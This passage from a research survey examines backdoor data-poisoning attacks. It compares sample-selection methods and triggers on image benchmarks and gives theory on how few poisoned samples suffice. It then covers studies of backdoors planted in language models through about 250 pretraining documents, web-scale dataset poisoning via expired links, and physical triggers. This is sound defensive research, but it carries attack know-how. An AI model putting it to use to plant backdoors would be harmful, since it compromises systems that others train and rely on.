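However, all four triggers left similar room for improvement, with success rates of 76% to 86% on randomly chosen images. The same paper's CIFAR-10 results include a much stronger trigger, a universal adversarial perturbation. The table shows these results averaged over three networks and four optimiser settings.

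| Trigger | Poisoned samples | ASR, random (%) | ASR, PFS (%) | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | 500 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 6.5 | 32% |
| Blended | 500 | 87.4 | 92.7 | 5.3 | 42% |
| BadNets | 500 | 93.5 | 97.1 | 3.6 | 56% |
| Universal perturbation | 250 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 1.7 | 92% |

(The paper's text gives the BadNets gain as 4.4 points, but its own table works out at 3.6. The 4.4 matches a different experiment.)

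Sample selection raises the ASR of the strongest trigger by the fewest percentage points, but it eliminates the largest share of that trigger's remaining failures. Neither column measures how many poisoned samples the attacker saves, which is what efficiency usually means here. A gain of 1.7 points near the top of the curve, where extra samples raise the ASR very slowly, might save the attacker many samples or make little practical difference.

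PFS improved the universal perturbation's success rate far more in tests that varied the victim's data augmentation than in tests that varied the optimiser. The average gain was 6.6 points across the augmentation tests, and 8 to 13 points when the victim used no augmentation. Both sets of tests used the same number of poisoned samples, but the trigger was weaker in several of the augmentation tests. Without augmentation, it reached only 84% to 90% success when the poisoned images were chosen at random. Much of the apparent interaction between trigger and selection therefore depends on how much the trigger's success rate can still improve.

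Room for improvement doesn't fully explain how much sample selection helps. On Tiny-ImageNet, when the victim randomly changed the colours of the training images, the universal perturbation succeeded on only 70% to 77% of inputs with random selection. PFS added less than 2 points, although it added 7 to 11 under every other kind of augmentation. Blended gained 7 to 10 points under the same colour changes. FUS added 3 to 5 points to the universal perturbation's success rate, so the choice of images still mattered. PFS may have picked the wrong images because it measures similarity before the victim alters the colours. The same combination did not fail on CIFAR-10, so it is hard to predict when this will happen.

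Sample selection does little for a very weak trigger. In Zhu and colleagues' smallest BadNets test, the attack failed with every selection method. The largest gains, in percentage points, come with triggers of intermediate strength, which the network is close to learning. Poor selection can still make a strong trigger fail, as Narcissus did on Tiny-ImageNet when only easy images carried it.

Wu, Sun and colleagues tested sample selection and trigger colours in clean-label attacks, and in one case the gains from the two were nearly additive. With 500 BadNets samples, selecting hard images alone added 49.5 points, using new trigger colours alone added 18.2, and doing both added 65.7.

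### Does the trigger change which images are best?

PFS compares each image with its triggered version, so a new trigger produces a new ranking. The forgetting counts in FUS also depend on the trigger, so FUS has to repeat its entire search for each new one.

The PFS paper reports that FUS outperformed PFS when the trigger was Blended and the victim was VGG-16. It gives two reasons: the FUS proxy was also a VGG-16, and Blended makes the clean and triggered versions of an image less alike, which slightly weakens PFS. If the second reason is right, the best selection method depends on the trigger, so sample selection and trigger design are not strictly orthogonal.

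Similarity is also limited as a general explanation of efficiency because it can at best rank images for a fixed trigger. A fainter trigger makes every clean image more like its triggered version. If similarity alone made poisoning efficient, the faintest triggers would need the fewest samples, but Turner and colleagues found the reverse.

Other selection methods work with several triggers without taking the trigger into account. The feature-coverage method in *Diversity Matters* chooses images before the attacker has picked a trigger, and it improved both BadNets and Blended on all three datasets. Selecting images by forgetting events counted on clean data also helped with both triggers in clean-label attacks. So much of an image's value to the attack seems not to depend on the trigger.

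A direct test would compare the images that one method picks for two different triggers. Two random lists of 500 from the 45,000 CIFAR-10 images outside the target class would share about 5 or 6 images (500 × 500 / 45,000). An overlap of several hundred would show that the trigger hardly affects the choice. An overlap near chance would be harder to interpret, because the method might also pick different images when run again with the same trigger.

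### Ninety per cent with 20 images

*Efficient trojan injection* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) combines trigger design with sample selection. According to its subtitle, the attack reaches a 90% success rate with 0.04% poisoned samples, which is 20 images on CIFAR-10. Combining the two makes sense if their gains roughly add up, but that success rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

A 90% attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what random selection would have achieved in the same set-up. With the plain BadNets patch and 20 to 27 randomly chosen images, the two papers compared earlier reported success rates of 81% and less than 1%. A rate of 90% would be a modest improvement on the first result and a huge one on the second.

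The 90% figure also stands out less than it did in 2023, because *Diversity Matters* and Yang and colleagues have both reported more than 95% with 20 images, and Yang and colleagues did so with correct labels. All three results come from the developers of the methods.

The paper has weaker standing than the published work. Li and colleagues, whose own paper shares several authors with it, name no conference or journal when they cite it and give only its address on OpenReview, a site conferences use to handle submissions and reviews. It is safest to treat the paper as an unpublished submission and its number as a claim that others still need to confirm.

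### Do they need the same access?

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker with access to only part of the training set cannot apply FUS directly, and they rule out ordinary universal perturbations for the same reason. Sample selection and trigger design both include some methods that need the victim's data and others that need only a public model.

The objection combines two requirements, a large pool of images to choose from and a proxy trained on the victim's data.

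The effect of a smaller pool on PFS depends on how many images the attacker can reach per poisoned sample, so attackers who need few samples lose the least. PFS draws its samples from a shortlist ten times as long as the number to be poisoned. For an attacker who poisons 500 images and can reach all of CIFAR-10, the shortlist is the top tenth of the dataset. If the attacker could reach only 5,000 random images, the shortlist would include all of them, and PFS would amount to random choice. If the attacker poisoned only 50 of those 5,000, the shortlist would again be the top tenth.

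The need for a proxy model is the greater difficulty for FUS. In a number-constrained attack, the attacker could still train one on the reachable images. It would guide sample selection less well than a proxy trained on the full dataset, but Li and colleagues don't test whether it would still help. An attacker who has only frog images can't train a proxy for the victim's task without finding images of the other classes elsewhere.

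PFS, the selection method in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, normally uses a feature extractor trained on the victim's dataset, which requires access that Li and colleagues call unrealistic. But PFS also works with an extractor trained on ImageNet, and *Diversity Matters* uses a public encoder, so neither method needs a model trained on the victim's data. The experiments in both papers still choose samples to poison from the whole training set, though.

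This objection does not apply within the target class. *Wicked Oddities* used a public neural network to choose target-class images to poison, which improved the attack considerably even when the attacker had access to only a fifth of the class.

The objection therefore still holds for FUS as published and for other methods that train a proxy on the full set. It doesn't rule out selection by a data-constrained attacker. Selection remains untested when every image the attacker can reach comes from one wrong class or from another domain. A public encoder could easily score such images, but the benefit might be small. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a single-class attack suffers from a lack of variety, and selection can't add images from other classes.

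### Do the gains survive in other hands?

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues compared random choice with three criteria borrowed from ordinary training. They trained a network on the clean training set, recorded the probabilities it assigned to each image, and chose images in one of three ways:

- least confidence: the lowest probability for the correct class;
- maximum entropy: the probabilities spread most evenly over all classes;
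- minimum margin: the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities.

Suppose the network gives one image probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and another 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the correct class first in both. Minimum margin picks the first image because the gap between its top two probabilities is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the second. The other two criteria pick the second image.

The researchers tested BadNets, Blended, SSBA (another name for ISSBA) and a low-frequency trigger on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with a PreAct-ResNet18 as the victim model. At a poisoning rate of 1%, random choice and minimum margin generally beat the other two criteria. At 10%, most methods performed about equally well. They concluded that finding a more effective and stable method than random choice was still an open problem.

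In an earlier version of the benchmark, from January 2024, Wu and colleagues more bluntly call random choice the best strategy in most cases, with least confidence and maximum entropy doing better only for BadNets on GTSRB at 10%. They suggest that training on poisoned data differs substantially from ordinary training, which makes it hard to judge a sample's value without considering the trigger.

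These results show that a sensible-looking score does not always beat random selection. The comparison includes neither FUS nor PFS, so it is not a failed replication of the main selection methods. All four attacks also change labels, while the criteria favour images that are hard for the network to classify. The last two sections suggested that such images are useful mainly when the labels stay correct, so the benchmark's negative result is roughly what one would expect.

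The poisoning rates are also high for a test of efficiency, and at 10% most triggers work no matter which images carry them. The conclusion that the problem is open is therefore broader than the evidence supports.

Researchers have provided better evidence by testing rivals' methods, which they have little reason to flatter. In the six settings of *Diversity Matters*, FUS beat random choice by an average of 4.2 points, PFS beat it by 4.9, and representation distance, the score from Wu and colleagues' *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, beat it by 7.8. Random choice did better in only one of the 18 comparisons, where it beat PFS by 0.4 points. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, however, FUS sometimes did worse than random choice.

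The clean-label gains have held up better. In a paper proposing a competing method, selecting samples by forgetting counts nearly doubled the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10. Selection therefore seems to help both kinds of attack, but in dirty-label attacks the gain is often a few points and not very dependable.

### What each approach costs

The times below are for CIFAR-10 and come from different papers and machines, so only the large differences mean much.

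| Approach | Data needed | Proxy or public model | Computation | Dependence on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, random images | Images to poison | None | Almost none | Augmentation and architecture can weaken the trigger |
| Universal perturbation | Whole training set | Clean proxy | 0.7 minutes for 500 samples, plus training the proxy | Augmentation can weaken the trigger |
| CLIP triggers | Reachable images; class names for CLIP-UAP | Public model | About 1 minute for 500 samples | The public model must suit the subject |
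| FUS | Whole training set | Fifteen proxy attacks | 9,150 seconds for each trigger | Loses some of its gain if the victim trains differently |
| Representation distance | Whole training set | Briefly trained proxy | 354 seconds | Open to the same mismatch as FUS |
| PFS | Whole training set in its tests | Clean or public extractor | 17 seconds, or 562 with training | Score ignores the victim's training settings |
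| Feature coverage | Whole training set in its tests | Public encoder | 21 seconds | Less effective with some optimisers and target classes |
| Target-class selection with a public network | All or part of the target class | Public network | One pass through the images | Smaller gains on unfamiliar subjects |

The gap in running time between FUS and PFS widens with the size of the dataset and the number of triggers. On Tiny-ImageNet, FUS took 106,284 seconds, almost 30 hours, while PFS took under two hours including the training of its extractor. An attacker who wanted to try four triggers on CIFAR-10 would need about 36,600 seconds with FUS. PFS would take about 613 seconds, because the attacker would train the extractor once and score the images four times.

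Computation is unlikely to stop an attacker, since the FUS search on CIFAR-10 takes about two and a half hours on a single A100. Access to the whole training set is much harder to get, and a faster method that still needs it does not help an attacker who controls only one of many data sources.

Selection methods and triggers both depend on the victim's settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* found that a mismatch between proxy and victim reduced the success of FUS and two other proxy-based selectors. Xia and colleagues, who introduced FUS, describe its selections as transferring well between settings. Both can be true, since a selection can lose part of its advantage and still beat random choice. But triggers can lose more. With VGG-16 and randomly selected images, the colour changes mentioned above lowered the universal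 perturbation's ASR from 91% without augmentation to 70%, a bigger drop than most selection methods could make up.

### A fair joint experiment

To find out how far the two really are independent, researchers would need to combine every trigger with every selection method, including random choice, and train the same victims on each combination. They would have to hold several things fixed:

- the images within the attacker's reach, and whether the labels may change;
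- whether poisoned samples replace the originals or join them, since this alone may account for some of the disagreement between papers;
- the trigger's strength, both in training and at test time;
- the target classes, the victim's training settings and the number of repeated runs;
- the amount of searching allowed, so that a method that tries many sets competes with the best of as many random ones.

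Researchers should vary the number of poisoned samples while keeping the other quantities fixed, and record how many samples each combination of selection method and trigger needs to reach attack success rates of, say, 50% and 90%. At 500 samples, a universal perturbation already has a success rate near 100%, while a faint patch on correctly labelled images may barely work. If selection cut the number of samples needed from 200 to 100 for one trigger and from 40 to 20 for another, the proportional benefit would be the same for both, even if the percentage-point gains at any single count were very different.

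## How few poisoned samples can suffice

Yang and colleagues needed 20 poisoned images on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA-8, although CelebA-8's training set is more than three times as large. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, the attack on CelebA-8 should have needed about 67. But the two datasets contain different pictures, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Most image experiments can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number either, because they keep the training set at one size. A larger dataset gives protection only if the attacker must poison a fixed share of it, rather than a fixed number of samples.

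### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor is possible. They consider a learner that chooses a binary classifier from a fixed family, such as all linear classifiers, and may choose any that fits the training set without error. A backdoor can exist only if some classifier in the family labels ordinary inputs correctly and triggered inputs wrongly.

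The memorisation capacity of a family of classifiers is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs such that, for any assignment of the two labels to the k sets, some classifier in the family gives those labels on the sets and still agrees with the true labelling on clean data with probability 1. The sets must therefore consist of inputs that clean data practically never include. For an attacker, the relevant sets are those produced by adding a permitted trigger to inputs from outside the target class. Manoj and Blum proved that an attack exists if the capacity for such sets is at least one, and that no attack meets their definition of success if it is zero. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors with different triggers at once.

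Linear classifiers are open to backdoors when the clean data leave some directions unused. If the inputs have d dimensions but the clean data vary in only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. Suppose 100 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a digit are black in every clean image. A linear classifier can then respond to those pixels in any way without changing its answer on any clean image, so the capacity is at least 100. Gu and colleagues relied on unused pixels like these when they put their first trigger in a corner that was dark in every clean digit. The attacker doesn't have to find the unused directions, because a random direction will usually work if there are enough unused dimensions.

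The same linear family cannot be backdoored if clean data can appear anywhere in a solid region and the trigger must keep inputs inside it, because two linear classifiers that agree on all the clean data are then the same classifier. Some other families can be backdoored even when clean data covers the whole input space. For example, suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true label switches twice along that line, and the family allows six switches. Giving one isolated point the wrong label adds two switches, so a classifier in the family can mislabel at least two such points.

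When an attack exists, the number m of poisoned samples that is enough for it is of the order of

[VC + log(1/δ)] / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisoned samples can be a vanishing share of the training set as long as there are enough of them.

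The formula greatly overestimates how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, so a linear classifier on them has a VC dimension of 3,073. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives more than 30,000 samples before any constant factor, but the image attacks described earlier needed 20. The estimate is so high because the formula covers the worst classifier that fits the data, which training seldom finds.

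### Speed of learning and model complexity

Capacity is a yes-or-no condition, and most large networks presumably meet it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured instead how readily a given model takes up a backdoor. They trained models to minimise

L(clean data) + β · L(poisoned data) + λ · Ω

where L is the loss, Ω measures the size of the model's parameters, and λ sets the strength of this penalty, called regularisation. At β = 0 the model ignores the poisoned samples, and at β = 1 it takes full account of them. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs falls as β rises. If it falls steeply near zero, the model picks up the backdoor even when the poisoned samples count for little.

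Cinà and colleagues condense the curve into its slope at β = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan(slope)

A flat curve gives 0, a slope of −1 gives 0.5 and a slope of −10 gives 0.94. For simple models, a formula gives the slope without retraining the model on poisoned data. The formula is based on influence functions, which estimate how one training example affects one prediction.

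The experiments covered four kinds of simple classifier, trained on pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, with 1,500 images per pair. The backdoor learning curves were steeper with weaker regularisation, more poisoned samples and larger or more visible triggers. For some settings, the classifier was accurate on clean images but hardly learned the backdoor, because strong regularisation kept its decision rule too simple to handle the trigger as well as the main task. Fewer settings had this result when the trigger was larger.

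The researchers also fine-tuned two networks on the ten classes of Imagenette. The table gives percentages.

| Network | Epochs | ASR, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | ASR, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6 | 95.9 | 88.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6 | 97.4 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0 | 97.8 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 95.1 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the larger network was about 30 points more vulnerable, and longer training added roughly 10 points. Both changes also improved clean accuracy, so a defender who chose the smaller network or stopped early would lose some of that accuracy. At 15%, these choices gave almost no protection. Both poisoning rates are very high compared with those in the earlier sections, and the experiment doesn't show how much regularisation would help against 20 well-chosen images.

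The slope itself works poorly for networks. ResNet-18 after ten epochs had a θ of 0.9955 at both poisoning rates, although the attack success rate was 41.6% at one and 88.0% at the other. The rescaling crowds all steep slopes together near 1. (Some defences look for individual samples that a network learns unusually fast, which is a different use of learning speed and belongs with the discussion of defences.)

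### A single poisoned sample

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one sample can be enough. Earlier proofs for a single sample assumed an attacker who knew all the training data or their exact distribution. The attacker here sees no training examples but knows

- the largest length R of any clean input, when each input is treated as a vector;
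- the number n of training samples;
- the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and its regularisation;
- the range of the model's outputs on clean data, from −B to B.

That is less knowledge than most proofs assume, but more than Li and colleagues give their attacker, who has no access to the details of training.

The attacker draws a random unit vector u and submits the sample r·u with the target label. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so with high probability its cosine with every training sample is below a small τ.

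For a linear classifier f, the proof idea is a tug-of-war. The training objective is ½‖f‖² plus C times the total hinge loss, which is zero for a sample once its score on the correct side reaches 1. Suppose training ended with the poisoned sample's score still below 1. The sample would then pull f along u with a force of Cr. The n clean samples could pull the other way with at most CnτR. The pulls balance at the end of training, so f would have a component of at least C(r − nτR) along u, and the poisoned sample's score would be at least Cr(r − nτR). If r is so large that this product exceeds 1, the starting assumption contradicts itself, and the model must have learned the sample. Solving for r gives the theorem's condition:

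r > ½ · [nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)]

At test time, the attacker adds B copies of the poisoned sample to an input. This raises the score by at least B. The clean score was at least −B, so the new score is at least zero and the model predicts the target class.

The single poisoned sample may have to be very large, and its required size grows with the dataset. With R = 1, C = 1, τ = 0.1 and 1,000 training samples, r must be about 100, which is 100 times the length of the longest clean input. With 10,000 samples, it must be about 1,000. But if the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data have no component, any r above 1/√C is enough, whatever the value of n, and the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as the clean one.

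The theorem also covers linear regression and ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit passes on positive values and outputs zero for negative ones. For regression, the attacker must hit an exact number instead of one side of a boundary, and needs to query the trained model to tune the trigger. For ReLU networks, the layers must be very wide, training must move the weights only slightly from their random starting values, and the attacker must know how fast the output can change near the poisoned sample. The networks must also have no bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its outputs. Without them, an input ten times as large gives an output ten times as large, so the attacker can amplify the trigger until it outweighs the rest of the input. Most practical networks have biases, and training moves their weights far from the starting values.

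Peinemann and colleagues say they don't study detection. Their proof doesn't rule out a victim noticing the sample, and a simple check for unusually long inputs would find one 100 times as long as the rest.

In experiments on seven datasets, a single poisoned sample gave the attack a 100% success rate on the classification tasks, including one where a ReLU network was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to separate vehicles from animals. The poisoned samples could have much smaller norms than the theorem requires. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned sample's norm was no larger than that of the largest clean image, but the pattern added at test time had a norm about four times as large. Adding such a large pattern would probably push most pixels outside the range an image file can store, so the result is better evidence that the model learned the backdoor than that an attacker could trigger it with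 a photograph.

### Trigger strength and the share of poisoned data

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a fraction π of the source class. (The classes are equally large, so π is twice the share of the whole training set.) Their data are two overlapping clouds of points with Gaussian noise. The attacker moves a fraction π of one cloud by a distance α in the trigger direction and relabels those points. The model is a single quadratic neuron:

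f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c

They compared two models. One has no squared term and represents a network whose internal features stay fixed during training. The other has a direction u that matches the trigger and represents a network that learns its features from the data.

In the linear model, poisoning shifts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A trigger of strength α at test time shifts the score by πα². To keep this shift constant as π falls, α must grow as π^(−1/2). With feature learning, poisoning gives the squared term a weight proportional to πα². On a triggered input, that term is about α², so the score shifts by πα⁴ and α only has to grow as π^(−1/4).

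If the attacker poisons a fraction 10,000 times smaller, the trigger must be 100 times as strong in the linear model (the square root of 10,000), but only 10 times as strong in the feature-learning model. A defender who calculated with the linear model would therefore expect a far more conspicuous trigger than the attacker needs. In both models, clean accuracy hardly changes when π is small. The success rate has a ceiling below 100%, but the formula never puts that ceiling below about 97.7%.

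This law has had only a limited test. Seddik and Seddik trained the neuron on artificial points instead of images, drawing them from Gaussian distributions with the class means and covariances of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents were near −1/2 and −1/4, as expected for data that satisfy the theory's assumptions. They also trained an ordinary network with and without feature learning, and feature learning reduced the trigger strength needed at every fraction they tried. The fractions ranged from 0.01 to 0.36, a 36-fold range, so the 10,000-fold example is an extrapolation.

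A single quadratic neuron leaves out hidden layers, other activation functions and most of feature learning, since the exact results use a u set to the ideal direction in advance. When the researchers trained u as well, it reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible overlap with the trigger. The exact theory also assumes unlimited data, so it covers only the share of poisoned samples, not their number, and can't by itself establish whether 250 samples are enough.

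### When the share matters

These theories are easier to reconcile if we separate models that can fit every training point from models that can't. Seddik and Seddik's neuron can't, because the clouds overlap and it has few parameters. Training therefore minimises the average error, in which each group is weighted by its share of the data. Strong regularisation imposes a similar trade-off on the classifiers of Cinà and colleagues. Manoj and Blum's learner fits both the clean and the poisoned samples without error, so adding clean samples doesn't displace the backdoor, and only the number of poisoned samples matters.

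The one-poison theorem covers both cases. In a direction that the clean data use, each additional clean sample may counteract the poison, so the attacker has to compensate with a larger poison sample, which is unnecessary in an unused direction. To succeed with few poisoned samples, an attacker therefore needs a trigger that clean data seldom contain and a model with spare capacity. Large language models with rare character strings as triggers probably come close to meeting both conditions.

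### About 250 documents in a language model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as many tokens per parameter. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained three models with each number, for a total of 72 models.

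Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a fixed trigger phrase and ended in random tokens, so that the model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the output is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough for the attack to work reliably at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model.

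The number of poisoned documents needed was near-constant across model sizes, but the results still differed somewhat. In Anthropic's published plots, the smallest model was the last to learn the backdoor with 250 documents, and its perplexity rise ended at about 240, compared with 400 to 520 for the others. With 500 documents, the four model sizes were hard to tell apart. The two largest models began to respond after seeing about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have fallen just short. The experiment shows only that the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 documents.

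In the main comparison, larger models also train on more clean data. A larger model may learn more from each example, which could partly hide any dilution of the poisoned samples by clean data. The runs that varied the amount of data for a fixed model size rule out strong dilution, but they cover only a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues tested a wider range by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate still followed the number of poisoned samples seen.

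This may be because each training step averages the loss over one batch, so a poisoned document supplies the same share of its batch however large the whole dataset is. Doubling the clean data halves the share of poisoned documents but doubles the number of steps, so the model still receives as many updates towards the backdoor. Clean data can weaken the attack only if the model forgets between those updates. The Pythia runs offer some support for this explanation, because packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

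Seddik and Seddik present their law as the theoretical counterpart of this result, but it predicts something weaker. If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed while the clean data grow 20-fold, the trigger still has to become about 2.1 times as strong with feature learning, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The comparison is loose because a phrase has no obvious "strength".

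They also found that the number of poisoned examples was the most important factor in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training on chosen examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. However, the training data always included as many refused harmful requests as poisoned examples, so the extra clean data were mostly unrelated to the behaviour under attack. Adding thousands of refusals might have weakened the backdoor more.

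Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the usual later training for helpfulness and safety, and they don't claim that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as inserting faults into code. It also considers the number of documents a minor obstacle compared with getting any chosen document into the training data.

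### Limits reported in 2026

Later work suggests that the number of poisoned samples needed depends heavily on the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors meant for models that carry out tasks as agents. It poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus for a 4-billion-parameter model. That is about 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times the amount in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

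The attack had a 0.2% success rate right after pretraining, even when the model had 32 attempts at each task. After later training, it worked in 20% to 24% of cases. So further training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor, and here it may have given the model the skills it needed to act on one. These results come from a single run with one trigger.

In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark that poisons instruction-following models on one chosen task, attack success varied with the content the attacker wanted to insert. The models generalised to years and places from a handful of examples, but 10 poisoned samples were too few for people's names, which are much more varied. Longer outputs were also harder to insert.

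*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a case in fine-tuning where diluting the poisoned data with clean data does weaken a backdoor. The backdoor makes a model answer in German when the user's name is Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. In runs with 128 examples per batch, adding clean data weakened an attack with 500 poisoned examples once the average batch held fewer than one of them. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% even as the clean data grew to 400,000 examples, when the average batch held only 0.48 poisoned examples. Sparse batches alone therefore can't explain why the smaller attack weakened. Dilution seems to matter mainly when an attack has barely enough poisoned examples to work.

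## Evidence outside the standard image benchmarks

Nearly all the experiments so far began with poisoned samples already in the training set. Most also used small photographs, triggers added by software, and a victim who trains on all the collected data. Deployed systems may differ in each of these ways.

### Can outsiders change collected data?

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get altered data into a large collection in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Maintainers of very large image collections usually publish a list of links and captions instead of the images. Each user then downloads the images, with no guarantee that a link still leads to the picture the maintainer saw.

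The researchers examined ten such collections and estimated that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. For $1,000, the share ranges across collections from 0.02% to 0.79% in the paper's text, but from 0.01% to 0.61% in its table. Older collections were more exposed, but one released during the study had 0.1% of its images at risk on the first day. These figures are from 2022 and 2023, and the exposure may have changed since.

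LAION-400M lists 408 million images, so 0.01% of it is about 40,000, far more than most of the attacks in earlier sections needed. To find out what such access could do, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained an open version of CLIP on it. They made the model misclassify one chosen image in 60% of attempts, and made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe in more than 90%. Neither attack is a backdoor, because each affects a single image and involves no trigger. The experiment shows that an outsider with a small budget could have altered a model's behaviour, but a backdoor might need more or fewer images.

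The attacker in this study can change an image but not its caption. This is not quite the clean-label setting, because putting a new image under an old caption creates a wrongly labelled example. An attacker who can't edit labels therefore needs a clean-label attack only if someone checks the images against their captions, which is hardly feasible for hundreds of millions of pairs.

Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does, so that users can reject replaced images. Collections built from Wikipedia snapshots can also preserve malicious edits that moderators soon remove from the site. Proposed remedies are to randomise the order in which pages enter the snapshot, or to hold edits back until moderators have had time to review them.

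Six of the ten collections adopted the recommended integrity checks, and the researchers added support for them to the most popular download tool. But these hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized picture, and they protect only users whose software runs them. Two older face collections already had hashes, but almost no third-party download tools checked them. Three collections that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

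The researchers also checked two of the collections for signs that somebody had already exploited the weakness. In one, the only suspicious site served advertisements. In the other, LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand sites and found nothing malicious. The search covered only one route into the data, so it cannot rule out attacks by other routes. The studies of physical objects, malware, text and active learning are also laboratory demonstrations, and none documents a backdoor that an outsider planted in a working system through its training data.

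### Why physical objects make difficult triggers

A digital trigger works only if someone can edit the image before it reaches the model. That is rarely possible with a camera at a door or on a car, so some researchers use objects that a person can wear or hold as triggers. But light changes an object's colours, the viewing angle changes its outline, and greater distance reduces the number of pixels it covers. A network that has memorised one fixed pattern may therefore not recognise the object.

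In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) pasted a digital picture of sunglasses onto faces in the training set, gave those faces the wrong label, and tested the network on photographs of people wearing real sunglasses. The attack succeeded on 17.3% of the test photographs. When the mislabelled training photographs showed people wearing real sunglasses instead, it succeeded on 99.5%.

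Earlier physical attacks changed labels because the content of a correctly labelled picture competes with the trigger, as with the patched birds. When Dao and colleagues added photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses, with the correct name, the ASR was zero. (The phone-screen test of Narcissus kept correct labels, but used a specially optimised square instead of an ordinary object.)

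### Distilling photographs of an object into clean-label poison

Dao and colleagues poison the training data without wrong labels or a visible trigger object. They use dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few artificial examples that have much the same effect on a model. Here the training set is photographs of the source class with the trigger object, labelled as the target class. The attacker adds faint noise to ordinary target-class images so that training on them changes the network in a similar way, and submits these images instead of the photographs.

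The researchers tried three measures of similarity. The first, parameter matching, compares where training leads. Let θ₀ be the current parameters of a proxy, θ* its parameters after several steps on the mislabelled photographs, and θ′ its parameters after one step on the poisoned images. The noise minimises

‖θ* − θ′‖² / ‖θ* − θ₀‖²

Suppose the proxy has a single parameter, which starts at 0 and would be moved to 10 by the mislabelled photographs. A step on the poisoned images that moves it to 2 gives a score of 64/100, or 0.64, while a step that moves it to 6 lowers the score to 0.16.

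Gradient matching uses the same cosine measure as Sleeper Agent. Feature matching resembles the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, but compares the average features of the poisoned and triggered images instead of pairing individual images. If two triggered photographs have feature values of 2 and 4, poisoned images with values of 1 and 5 count as a perfect match because both sets average 3, although no individual pair matches.

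For the face task, Dao and colleagues combined photographs of ten volunteers with pictures of 90 people from PubFig. The volunteers also posed with seven accessories, which gave 9,790 trigger photographs. The second task was to tell 46 kinds of animal apart, and the triggers were a tennis ball, a phone or a book next to a cat. The victim started from a pretrained network and trained either its last layer or all of it. The attacker poisoned 10% of the target class, or 26 to 30 images, with changes of up to 16/255. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over three runs.

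| Trigger | Part trained | Mislabelled photographs | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
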